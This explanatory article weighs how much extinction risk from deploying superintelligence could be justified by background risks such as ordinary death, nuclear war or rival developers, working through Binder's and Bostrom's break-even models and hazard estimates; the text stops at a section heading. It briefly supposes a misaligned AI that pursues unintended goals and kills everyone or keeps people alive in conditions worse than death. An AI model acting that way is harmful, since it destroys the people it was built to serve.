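# How much deployment risk from advanced AI does background risk justify?

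## What does it mean to say that background risk justifies AI risk?

Several companies aim to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if it is far ahead of human ability, superintelligence. It might kill everyone, for instance by pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but it might also cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing and help governments avoid wars. The argument from background risk holds that people remain in danger if they decline to deploy such a system, since they still die of illness and old age and face war, pandemics and other catastrophes. On this view, the risk of deploying should be compared with the risk of not deploying, and a considerable chance of disaster from AI may be worth taking if not deploying is dangerous enough.

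The usual illustration is medical. A healthy person should refuse a pill that has a one-in-ten chance of killing them, but a patient with a few months to live may reasonably take it if it offers some prospect of a cure, even when nobody has yet shown that it works. The pill is equally dangerous in both cases, but refusing it is much worse for the patient. Drug regulators accept a version of this reasoning. Since 1992, the US accelerated approval procedure has allowed companies to sell drugs for serious conditions before proving that they benefit patients.

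The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers an example from surgery. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live several more months without an operation. The chance of a fatal cardiac event on any one day is small, but it gradually rises, and the risk accumulates over time. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death but offers many years of better health if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how the patient feels about risk, how much they care about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

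In 2023 Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy published an article in the magazine Nautilus titled *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. Bostrom objects that roulette is the wrong comparison and offers heart surgery instead. A roulette player can put the revolver down and walk away unharmed, but a patient who refuses surgery still has heart disease. The two analogies differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts, so a person could accept the surgical one and still think building superintelligence is far too dangerous. The drug example adds a difficulty that surgery mostly lacks. A heart surgeon can tell the patient how often the operation kills, but nobody knows the odds for a drug without proper trials, and the same is true of an AI system unlike any built before.

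### The terms of the comparison

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment risk | d | The probability that deploying an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe, here usually the death of everyone |
| Background risk | | The danger people face if nobody deploys the system |
| Background hazard | h | Background risk expressed as a probability per year |
| Removable background risk | | The part of background risk that a successful deployment would eliminate |
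| Rate of safety progress | s | The yearly proportional rate at which further work lowers deployment risk |
| Break-even risk | d* | The deployment risk at which deploying now and waiting longer are equally good |

A hazard is the chance that something happens in a given period, provided it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, but the probability of the event over several periods is less than their sum. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. With a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−ht). A hazard of one percent a year therefore gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe within 50 years and 63 percent within a century.

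If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, therefore reject the idea that a civilisation could make itself safe by freezing its technology, because staying for ever in a frozen state that carries any danger eventually leads to catastrophe.

Writers on the subject define catastrophe differently. Bostrom defines deployment risk as the probability that AI causes human extinction or, if some people would survive, the expected share of the population that dies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also include any loss of human welfare as complete and permanent as extinction. Gan models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could happen without killing everyone. How alarming a deployment risk of 20 percent is therefore depends on the definition used.

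Break-even risk, d*, is the level of deployment risk at which the gain from waiting another year equals the loss. Suppose that deployment risk is 20 percent and that safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18 percent, a gain of two percentage points. The loss is a year's exposure to the dangers the system would have removed, plus a year without its other benefits. Waiting is better as long as the gain is larger than the loss. But a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller gain, so each further year of research lowers the risk by less than the year before. People should therefore wait while deployment risk is above d* and deploy once it falls below. Only removable background risk counts toward the loss, because a danger that would persist after deployment gives nobody a reason to deploy.

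Background risk and deployment risk depend on time in different ways. Background risk is mostly a state risk, a danger that comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, which, if nobody can deflect them, are more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Deployment risk is mostly a transition risk, a danger that comes from moving into a new situation and whose total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, called this a step risk. In the surgical analogy, the diseased heart is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk.

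Delay alone does not change a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with the economist Charles Jones's 2016 model, also named after Russian roulette, in which each risky new technology is another pull of the trigger. Moving a pull earlier or later does not change the chance of death, and only stopping the game lowers it. An argument for waiting to deploy AI therefore needs the further premise that people will use the time to make the system safer, which the rate s quantifies.

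AI also blurs the division, because a model already in use is itself a source of state risk. Gan therefore assigns one hazard to each month that a model of a given capability operates and another to each advance to a stronger model. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so the monthly hazard adds up to more while the hazard from advances stays the same. Pausing development completely removes the hazard from advances for as long as the pause lasts, but the monthly hazard continues.

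### Three kinds of background risk

People who invoke background risk may mean ordinary death, catastrophes unrelated to AI, or AI systems built by someone else. How much deployment risk each can justify depends partly on whose interests count, on which there are two main positions.

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms them, and one can weigh that harm directly against the deaths they already face.

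The impersonal view also counts the people who could live in the future. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

Of the three dangers, ordinary death kills by far the most people. Bostrom puts the toll of disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 people a day, and everyone now alive will die of something unless medicine changes radically. But these deaths come one at a time while other people are born, so ordinary death does not threaten the survival of humanity. On the person-affecting view, it can justify a large deployment risk, since each living person is in something like the position of the heart patient. On the impersonal view, it justifies much less, because deploying advanced AI might end humanity and with it a future that ordinary death leaves intact.

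Catastrophes that don't involve AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, are more like the disaster that deployment might cause than ordinary death is. A bad enough one would also end humanity, so they matter on both views. However, they are much less likely in any one year than ordinary death, and most wars and pandemics would leave survivors who could rebuild. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in a given year, so nearly all of the risk in this category must come from human activity. The philosopher Toby Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the dangers humanity poses to itself overtook the natural ones only in the 20th century, with the atomic bomb. Bostrom expects these human-made dangers to keep rising as other powerful technologies appear. How much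 deployment risk these catastrophes justify depends on their yearly probability, for which there is little direct evidence, and on how much of the danger an AI system could remove.

AI built by other developers is a background risk, but unlike diseases and asteroids, rival developers react to one another's decisions. A company may reason that holding back its own, safer system protects nobody, because a rival will deploy a dangerous one next year regardless. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that the danger depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical matters. In a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would strike every competitor whoever caused it, so the same loss appears in each competitor's calculation and cancels out of the condition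 that determines when to deploy. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow the race in this model.

This third danger can justify a very high deployment risk or none at all. If rivals will certainly go ahead, and deploying early would stop them or protect people from their systems, the case resembles the one for surgery. If rivals are hurrying only because they expect everyone else to hurry, each developer helps create the risk that the others cite, and an agreement to slow down might remove that risk without any deployment.

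### Whether, when and how fast

People in this debate tend to conflate three decisions: whether to ever deploy an advanced AI system, when to deploy it, and how fast to develop the technology.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A heart patient may be right to have the operation at some point and still be wise to wait three months for a better surgeon. Similarly, showing that a 30 percent deployment risk is better than never having the technology does not show that it is better than a 10 percent risk five years later. A patient's willingness to have surgery is also not enough to determine how quickly a hospital should introduce new procedures. Faster AI development changes the conditions under which people later decide about deployment, including how much safety research they have finished and how close behind their rivals are.

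Bostrom separates the last two decisions by splitting the time before launch into the period from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. He thinks the first period is hard to alter, since it depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment in a highly competitive industry. Company leaders and policymakers may have more control over the pause. He also notes that there may be no single launch date, because companies may release systems in stages and integrate them gradually into the economy. The models use one date for simplicity, but he expects the main considerations to apply to gradual deployment too.

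### From Binder to Bostrom

Parts of the argument are older than its present form. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays in technological progress could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared state risks with step risks. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom acknowledged in the book that the person-affecting view favours speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. The guide also reports that he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

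In 2021, Binder built a small mathematical model that weighed the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence against the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. Background risk in this model meant extinction from other causes. Economists, meanwhile, were asking how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. In one version, the AI also lowers ordinary mortality. Houlden extended that work the same year by adding growth from sources other than AI and safety gains from pausing. In their revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner described a growing literature and objected that much of it treated stagnation as perfectly safe.

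Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used the deaths of individual people as the background risk, rather than the extinction of humanity, as Binder had. It also adopted the person-affecting view throughout. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom explained that he had first planned to include an impersonal analysis as well, but left it out for length and might never write it. He added that judging which timeline is best all things considered also requires weighing important factors that the paper does not cover.

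The change of view surprised readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the paper "a bit of a shock" and said its exclusive attention to living people was very uncharacteristic of its author. Within the year, the same trade-off had entered the debate about regulating AI companies. In a November 2026 study of proposals to slow frontier development, Gan values an extra month of delay using the same condition as Binder and Bostrom, weighing the safety gained from that month against the danger people face during it. Unlike them, Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

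## How much AI risk is worth taking to escape other extinction risks?

Suppose that people care only about whether humanity survives, and that they must either deploy an advanced AI system today or never deploy one. Let b be the probability that something other than AI wipes out humanity if they decline, and b′ the probability that it still does so after a successful deployment. If they decline, humanity survives with probability 1 − b. If they deploy, humanity has to survive both the deployment and whatever background risk remains, which has a probability of (1 − d)(1 − b′). Deploying is better when

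(1 − d)(1 − b′) > 1 − b, which is the same as d < (b − b′)/(1 − b′).

If background risk is 10 percent and a successful system would cut it to 2 percent, deploying improves humanity's chances as long as deployment risk is below 0.08/0.98, or about 8 percent. A system that removed the background risk entirely would justify a deployment risk of up to 10 percent. If the system would leave background risk unchanged (b′ = b), the limit is zero, however large b is. Here too, only removable background risk can justify deployment risk. A system that made other dangers worse, for example by helping people build biological weapons, would lower humanity's chances even if deployment risk were zero.

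### Danger that AI cannot remove

Economists have studied how an unavoidable danger affects people's attitude to other risks, and the answer depends on what people are trading. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) studied how much a person would pay to lower one risk of death when other causes might kill them anyway. They found that, under reasonable assumptions about attitudes to risk, background mortality lowers this amount. If someone has a 50 percent chance of dying from an illness this year, eliminating a separate 2 percent risk raises their chance of survival by only one percentage point, compared with almost two points for someone whose background risk is 1 percent. They conclude that large background risks can matter a great deal and small ones hardly at all. The yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is small on nearly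 every estimate, so it gives people little reason to care less about AI risk.

An unavoidable risk to a person's wealth can make them more cautious about other risks. *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk* (Gollier and Pratt, 1996) describes a condition on preferences under which adding a background gamble that loses money on average makes people more averse to every other independent risk. For such people, a bad gamble never becomes attractive because they already face another one. A worker who might lose their job, for instance, has reason to hold fewer shares. These results concern individuals and apply to the survival of a species only by analogy. Still, they count against the idea that people already in danger have less to lose from one more gamble.

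### When to deploy

Binder's 2021 model includes the option of deploying a safer system later, which a choice between now and never leaves out. It assumes that developers can build a superintelligent system at any time, and that a safe system would bring humanity lasting security while an unsafe one would cause extinction. The only aim is to make the secure outcome as likely as possible, so the model doesn't count any suffering or ordinary deaths along the way.

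With a constant background hazard h, humanity survives until year t with probability e^(−ht). A system that people deploy in that year is safe with probability 1 − d(t), where d(t) is the deployment risk at that time. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance of success:

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − d(t)).

Over a short period, the chance of surviving until deployment falls at the proportional rate h. People should wait while the chance of a safe system is rising at a proportional rate above h, and deploy when the two rates are equal.

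To turn this into a number, suppose that deployment risk falls exponentially at the rate s. The chance of a safe system then rises by s × d each year, which is a proportional gain of sd/(1 − d). Setting this gain equal to h and solving for d gives the break-even risk:

d* = h/(h + s).

For example, suppose the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress reduces deployment risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. If deployment risk is 5 percent, waiting a year lowers it by about 0.5 percentage points, roughly five times the background risk for that year. If deployment risk is 0.5 percent, waiting a year lowers it by only about 0.05 points, or half the background risk. Waiting breaks even at a deployment risk of about 1 percent.

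| Background hazard (h), per year | Break-even risk (d*) when s = 10% | Wait if deployment risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |

When the hazard h is much smaller than the rate of safety progress s, d* is close to h/s. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the acceptable deployment risk is about equal to the risk humanity faces from other causes over ten years.

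Faster safety progress lowers the break-even risk, because each year of waiting then removes more of the deployment risk. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, doubling s from 10 to 20 percent halves d* to about 0.5 percent, while cutting s to 1 percent raises d* to 9 percent. The wait can still be shorter when the break-even risk is lower, because deployment risk also falls faster. Starting from a deployment risk of 20 percent, reaching break-even takes about 18 years when s is 20 percent and 30 years when s is 10 percent.

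If research makes no progress, d* rises to 100 percent. Binder concludes more generally that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, people should eventually deploy the system however dangerous it is, because otherwise they are certain to go extinct at some point. This conclusion is valid within the model, but it depends on the hazard lasting forever and on a safe system removing it completely.

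The rule can also go wrong when safety progress is uneven, because it compares only the gains and losses of a short delay. Suppose that deployment risk is 20 percent, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and research will achieve nothing for ten years and then halve the deployment risk. Under the rule, we should deploy at once, because waiting another month would not make deployment safer. But deploying now gives an 80 percent chance of survival, while waiting ten years gives about 89 percent. People who expect a breakthrough therefore have to consider longer delays as well.

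### How large is the hazard without AI?

Binder was surprised by how easily the model justified risks of a few percent. Whether such risks are justified in practice depends on the real value of h, which should include only extinction risks from sources other than AI.

The firmest evidence concerns natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated limits on this risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the probability would be about one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not ruled out. The same reasoning applied to the two-million-year record of the genus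 *Homo* gives the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

A species that dies out early leaves nobody to study its history, so the human record might make extinction seem less likely than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this by modelling how long a species takes to produce scientists. In their simplest model, the correction raised the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, even when scientists were extremely slow to appear. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and would therefore have a short record. The record became uninformative only when the researchers assumed that the process almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which they considered implausible.

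The bounds on natural extinction risk cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they don't limit the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The researchers illustrate this with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times the highest of the natural bounds.

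The best-known estimates of human-made dangers come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with AI contributing one in ten and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that he also assigns about 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 to other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Without AI, the total is between 7 and 9 percent, depending on how one combines the figures, or slightly under 0.1 percent a year.

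That is probably too high a value for h. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, including a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover, so his figures cover more than extinction. He also warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. More than half of the total comes from the unforeseen and other human-made dangers, so using all of it means assuming that an AI system would remove threats nobody has yet identified.

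In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen since the book, with mixed changes for pandemics. These revisions hardly affect the total, since even tripling the nuclear estimate would add only 0.2 percentage points.

Forecasters give much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on mostly short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They were 0.074 percent for nuclear war, 0.01 percent for engineered pathogens, 0.0018 percent for natural pathogens and 0.0043 percent for other natural causes, or about 0.09 percent together. Their median for extinction from all causes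 was 1 percent, and subtracting the 0.38 percent for AI leaves about 0.6 percent. The 0.09 and 0.6 percent figures differ because medians do not add up exactly and because forecasters may have allowed for dangers that the tournament did not list.

It is unclear how much to trust such small numbers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Its shorter account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence of accuracy over eighty, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

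Newer work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since revised, reports that the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 5 percent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026. That figure includes AI, so it is only an upper limit on the risk from other causes. In October 2026 a Lancet commission examined 17 global threats. Cribb's *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026) reports its finding that two of them, nuclear war and malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100, with climate breakdown a danger in later centuries. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) describes the likelihood of both as low. Of these two threats, only nuclear war counts toward a background risk that excludes AI.

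| Estimate | Hazard (h), per year | Break-even risk (d*) when s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, lowest bound | under 0.0001% | about 0.001% |
| Natural causes, near-certain bound | under 0.007% | about 0.07% |
| Superforecasters, named causes except AI | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, all causes minus AI | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Metaculus, AI included | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Ord, all causes except AI | 0.07–0.09% | 0.7–0.9% |

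Alarming figures for nuclear war or pandemics are often for disasters that most of humanity would survive. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Harvard Kennedy School gives their median answer as 5 percent, or roughly 0.24 percent a year. Treating that as the annual risk of extinction would justify a deployment risk of more than 2 percent. If one such catastrophe in a hundred led to extinction, the justified risk would be about 0.02 percent.

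The tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. Its superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over fifty times the chance they gave for nuclear extinction. The gap is understandable, since to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth and, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The risk of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is still a strong reason to want protection, but the comparison should count it as lives lost. Counting it as extinction would make it look as bad as the extinction that deployment itself might cause.

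The same sources put AI risk well above these break-even levels. Ord estimates AI risk at 10 percent, while his other figures justify accepting less than 1 percent. Superforecasters gave 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, and those who answered a follow-up survey gave 1 percent for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Their other forecasts justify accepting no more than about 0.08 percent. These comparisons are rough, because a forecast for AI over many decades already allows for future safety work and covers more than the launch of one system. But if the forecasts are a fair guide to deployment risk, deploying immediately would be right only if safety research lowered that risk by less than about 0.8 percent of its current value each year. This holds for both Ord's figures and the superforecasters' higher hazard, though they differ widely on how dangerous the world is.

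### Would the danger end?

Binder's model assumes that a safe system ends background risk for good. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad questions a broader version of that assumption, the "time of perils" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, but the argument also bears on deployment. Thorstad starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same extinction risk r. In that model, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. That is four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. People who think the risk is high now can therefore expect a vast future only if they also expect the risk to fall a long way and stay low.

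Thorstad doubts that it will. People who think humanity is in unusual danger mostly blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. Greater wisdom or cooperation might help, but Thorstad sees no sign of changes large enough to cut the risk many times over. Safety technologies can also create dangers. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing such machines for that reason.

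Persistent danger changes the break-even formula. Suppose that a successful deployment lowers the hazard from h to h′ instead of to zero, and that people want humanity to last as long as possible on average. After a success, humanity lasts another 1/h′ years on average. Waiting one more year gains that year itself and raises the chance of a success by sd, but it also puts at risk the success that people would otherwise have had, at a cost of h(1 − d). Setting 1 + sd/h′ equal to h(1 − d)/h′ gives

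d* = (h − h′)/(h + s).

With a hazard of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, a system that removed all the danger would justify a deployment risk of about 1 percent. One that removed half would justify about 0.5 percent, and one that removed a tenth about 0.1 percent. If the danger were just as high afterwards, the system would justify no risk. As in the single choice, a high estimate of present danger is not enough to support an early deployment without an explanation of why the danger would fall afterwards.

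The formula also shows that nearly all of the extreme tolerance for deployment risk comes from assuming that no safer system will ever be available. Under that assumption, s is zero and people compare only two futures. In Thorstad's model, for people who could otherwise expect four centuries, a future of 999 centuries would then be worth a 99.6 percent chance of extinction. Even a fall in background risk from 20 to 10 percent a century would justify a deployment risk of about 56 percent. But if safety research lowers deployment risk by 10 percent a year, the break-even risk in the first case drops to about 2 percent.

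Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every threat, so the objection does not refute Binder's assumption. The assumption is still demanding, because a system would have to keep new weapons and accidents in check for as long as people count on the benefit. A system that did so by permanently controlling every government might also be a catastrophe under Ord's definition, which includes inescapable dystopia. Advocates of early deployment who appeal to the end of background risk would have to include that outcome in deployment risk.

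### Whose survival counts?

The hazard in the formula is the chance that all of humanity dies out, but governments and companies usually care more about their own survival. Binder points out that this makes them willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity. With 10 percent safety progress, a government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would deploy once the AI risk had fallen to 9 percent. If the chance of human extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk has fallen to 1 percent. The same gap exists between individuals and humanity, because a person's yearly chance of dying is far higher than the species' chance of extinction. Fear of what rival developers might do can widen the gap.

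Binder concludes that publishing safety research could increase the total danger. Suppose that deployment risk is 15 percent and that researchers publish a technique that lowers it to 8 percent. The threatened government would now deploy immediately, although humanity would do better if it waited. Publication could therefore leave humanity less safe if the government would otherwise have held back long enough for someone to develop a much safer system. But if the government would otherwise have waited five years and deployed at 9 percent risk, publication still leaves humanity slightly safer.

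## How much AI risk is worth taking to escape ordinary death?

Ordinary death is far more likely in any year than human extinction, so the person-affecting view can justify much larger risks with AI. Bostrom's simplest model compares the life expectancy of people alive today if superintelligence is deployed immediately with their life expectancy if it is never deployed.

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If deployment has a probability d of killing everyone at once, the average becomes (1 − d) × 1,400 years,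 which is more than 40 as long as d is below 97 percent.

The general version also allows for better lives. Let h be a person's yearly chance of dying now and h′ the chance after a successful deployment, and let q and q′ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Deploying immediately is better than never deploying when

d < 1 − (q × h′)/(q′ × h).

If life after success were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If superintelligence did little about ageing, so that life expectancy were 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33 percent for lives of the same quality and 67 percent for lives twice as good.

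A reader of the forum version objected that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, which almost anyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The model also assigns a value of zero to a failed deployment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. Other readers feared that it might keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower the tolerable chance.

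### What changes when people can wait

The 97 percent figure assumes that nobody will ever have a safer system to deploy. In his next model, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. If they deploy in year t, their average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−ht))/h + e^(−ht) × (1 − d(t))/h′.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before deployment. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that deployment succeeds and by the 1/h′ years that follow a success. Suppose that deployment risk falls at the rate s. Waiting stops being worthwhile when E(t) stops rising, which happens at

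d* = (h − h′)/(h + s).

The previous section derived the same formula for humanity's survival, using the species' chance of extinction instead of a person's chance of dying. Bostrom's 40 years correspond to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the 0.1 percent used earlier for extinction. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the break-even risk is about 19 percent.

If s is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − h′/h, which is again 97 percent, so the whole drop from 97 to 19 percent comes from the option to wait. Even progress of 1 percent a year lowers the break-even risk to 69 percent.

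The resulting delays are mostly short. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that the best delay is about 8 months if deployment risk starts at 20 percent, 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent and 13.8 years if it starts at 80 percent. One entry in his table is wrong. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model got 31.4.

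The same reader calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Starting from a 20 percent risk with 10 percent progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and deployment risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations would therefore wait much longer than the purely person-affecting answer suggests.

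### How many people die while others wait?

Bostrom's model sets the annual risk of death at 2.5 percent, which is one divided by 40 years. That would be right if people had the same chance of dying at every age, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that is a death rate of about 0.76 percent, less than a third of the rate in his model.

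Bostrom does not put this rate into his formula. With this rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the formula gives a break-even risk of roughly 6 percent instead of 19, because the timing decision depends on how many people die during the wait. The now-or-never limit stays at 97 percent, since it depends only on how long people live on average.

| Rate of safety progress (s), per year | Extinction from other causes, h = 0.1% | Ordinary death at today's rate, h = 0.76% | Ordinary death in Bostrom's model, h = 2.5% |
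|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 39% | 69% |
| 5% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |

The 6 percent figure applies to a decision about the next year or so. Over a longer wait the hazard rises, because on the person-affecting view only people alive today count, and they are getting older. Newborns keep the world's death rate low, but they don't join this group.

A simple way to allow for ageing is to start the annual death rate at 0.76 percent and let it grow by just under 4 percent a year, which gives the same average remaining life as Bostrom's model, 40 years. The rate is then about 1.1 percent after ten years and 1.6 percent after twenty, and takes over thirty years to reach 2.5 percent. About 9 percent of people now alive die in the first decade, compared with 22 percent under a constant 2.5 percent rate.

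The break-even risk rises with the death rate, to about 9 percent after ten years and 13 percent after twenty. If deployment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should then wait about eight years, instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table. This estimate is rough, but the wait should clearly be longer than in the table, because a constant hazard puts too many deaths in the near future and so exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

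### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes what people care about, first by letting them value distant years less than near ones, which economists call discounting. At a rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The now-or-never limit falls from 97 to 44 percent. With 10 percent safety progress, the break-even risk in the timing model falls from 19 to 16 percent.

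Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of only 0.1 percent a year, the best choice without discounting is to deploy at once. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice is to wait 142 years, so in practice nobody now alive would see the result.

Better lives after success have the opposite effect. If people discount at 3 percent and life after success is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to about 26 percent. In Bostrom's tables, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements have a limited effect, because however good that life is, people lose at most a fixed share of its value to death and discounting with each year of waiting, here 5.5 percent. Even if life after success were infinitely good, they should wait whenever deployment risk exceeded about 35 percent.

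| Assumptions (s = 10%) | Break-even risk, h = 2.5% | Break-even risk, h = 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 19% | 6% |
| With 3% discounting | 16% | 5% |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good | 26% | 16% |
| With 3% discounting and life infinitely good | 35% | 27% |

Discounting therefore has opposite effects in different rows. Impatient people care less about success that brings only longer life, because most of the gain comes centuries from now. When success also makes life much better, they want the improvement soon. At today's death rate, about four-fifths of the pressure to hurry in the last row comes from impatience and a fifth from people dying, so an argument for speed that relies on much better lives is mostly about how soon the survivors get them.

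In the models so far, 1,400 years of life are also worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom thinks few people would agree, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year add less value than the one before. In his main case, the value of a life rises with its discounted, quality-adjusted length to the power 0.74.

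With this change, and still with 3 percent discounting and doubled quality of life, the best wait from a 50 percent starting risk rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at deployment is then about 21 percent instead of roughly 25. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best choice is to wait about a year instead of deploying immediately.

This is still mild caution. Doubling someone's remaining life raises its value by two-thirds, so a person with these preferences would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death for the doubling. Many people who would reject the coin flip would surely reject that offer too. Haggstrom expects that an average person, offered life to the age of 1,000, would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. That is a guess rather than a survey result, but Bostrom's estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody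 knows whether they hold for lifespans of centuries.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

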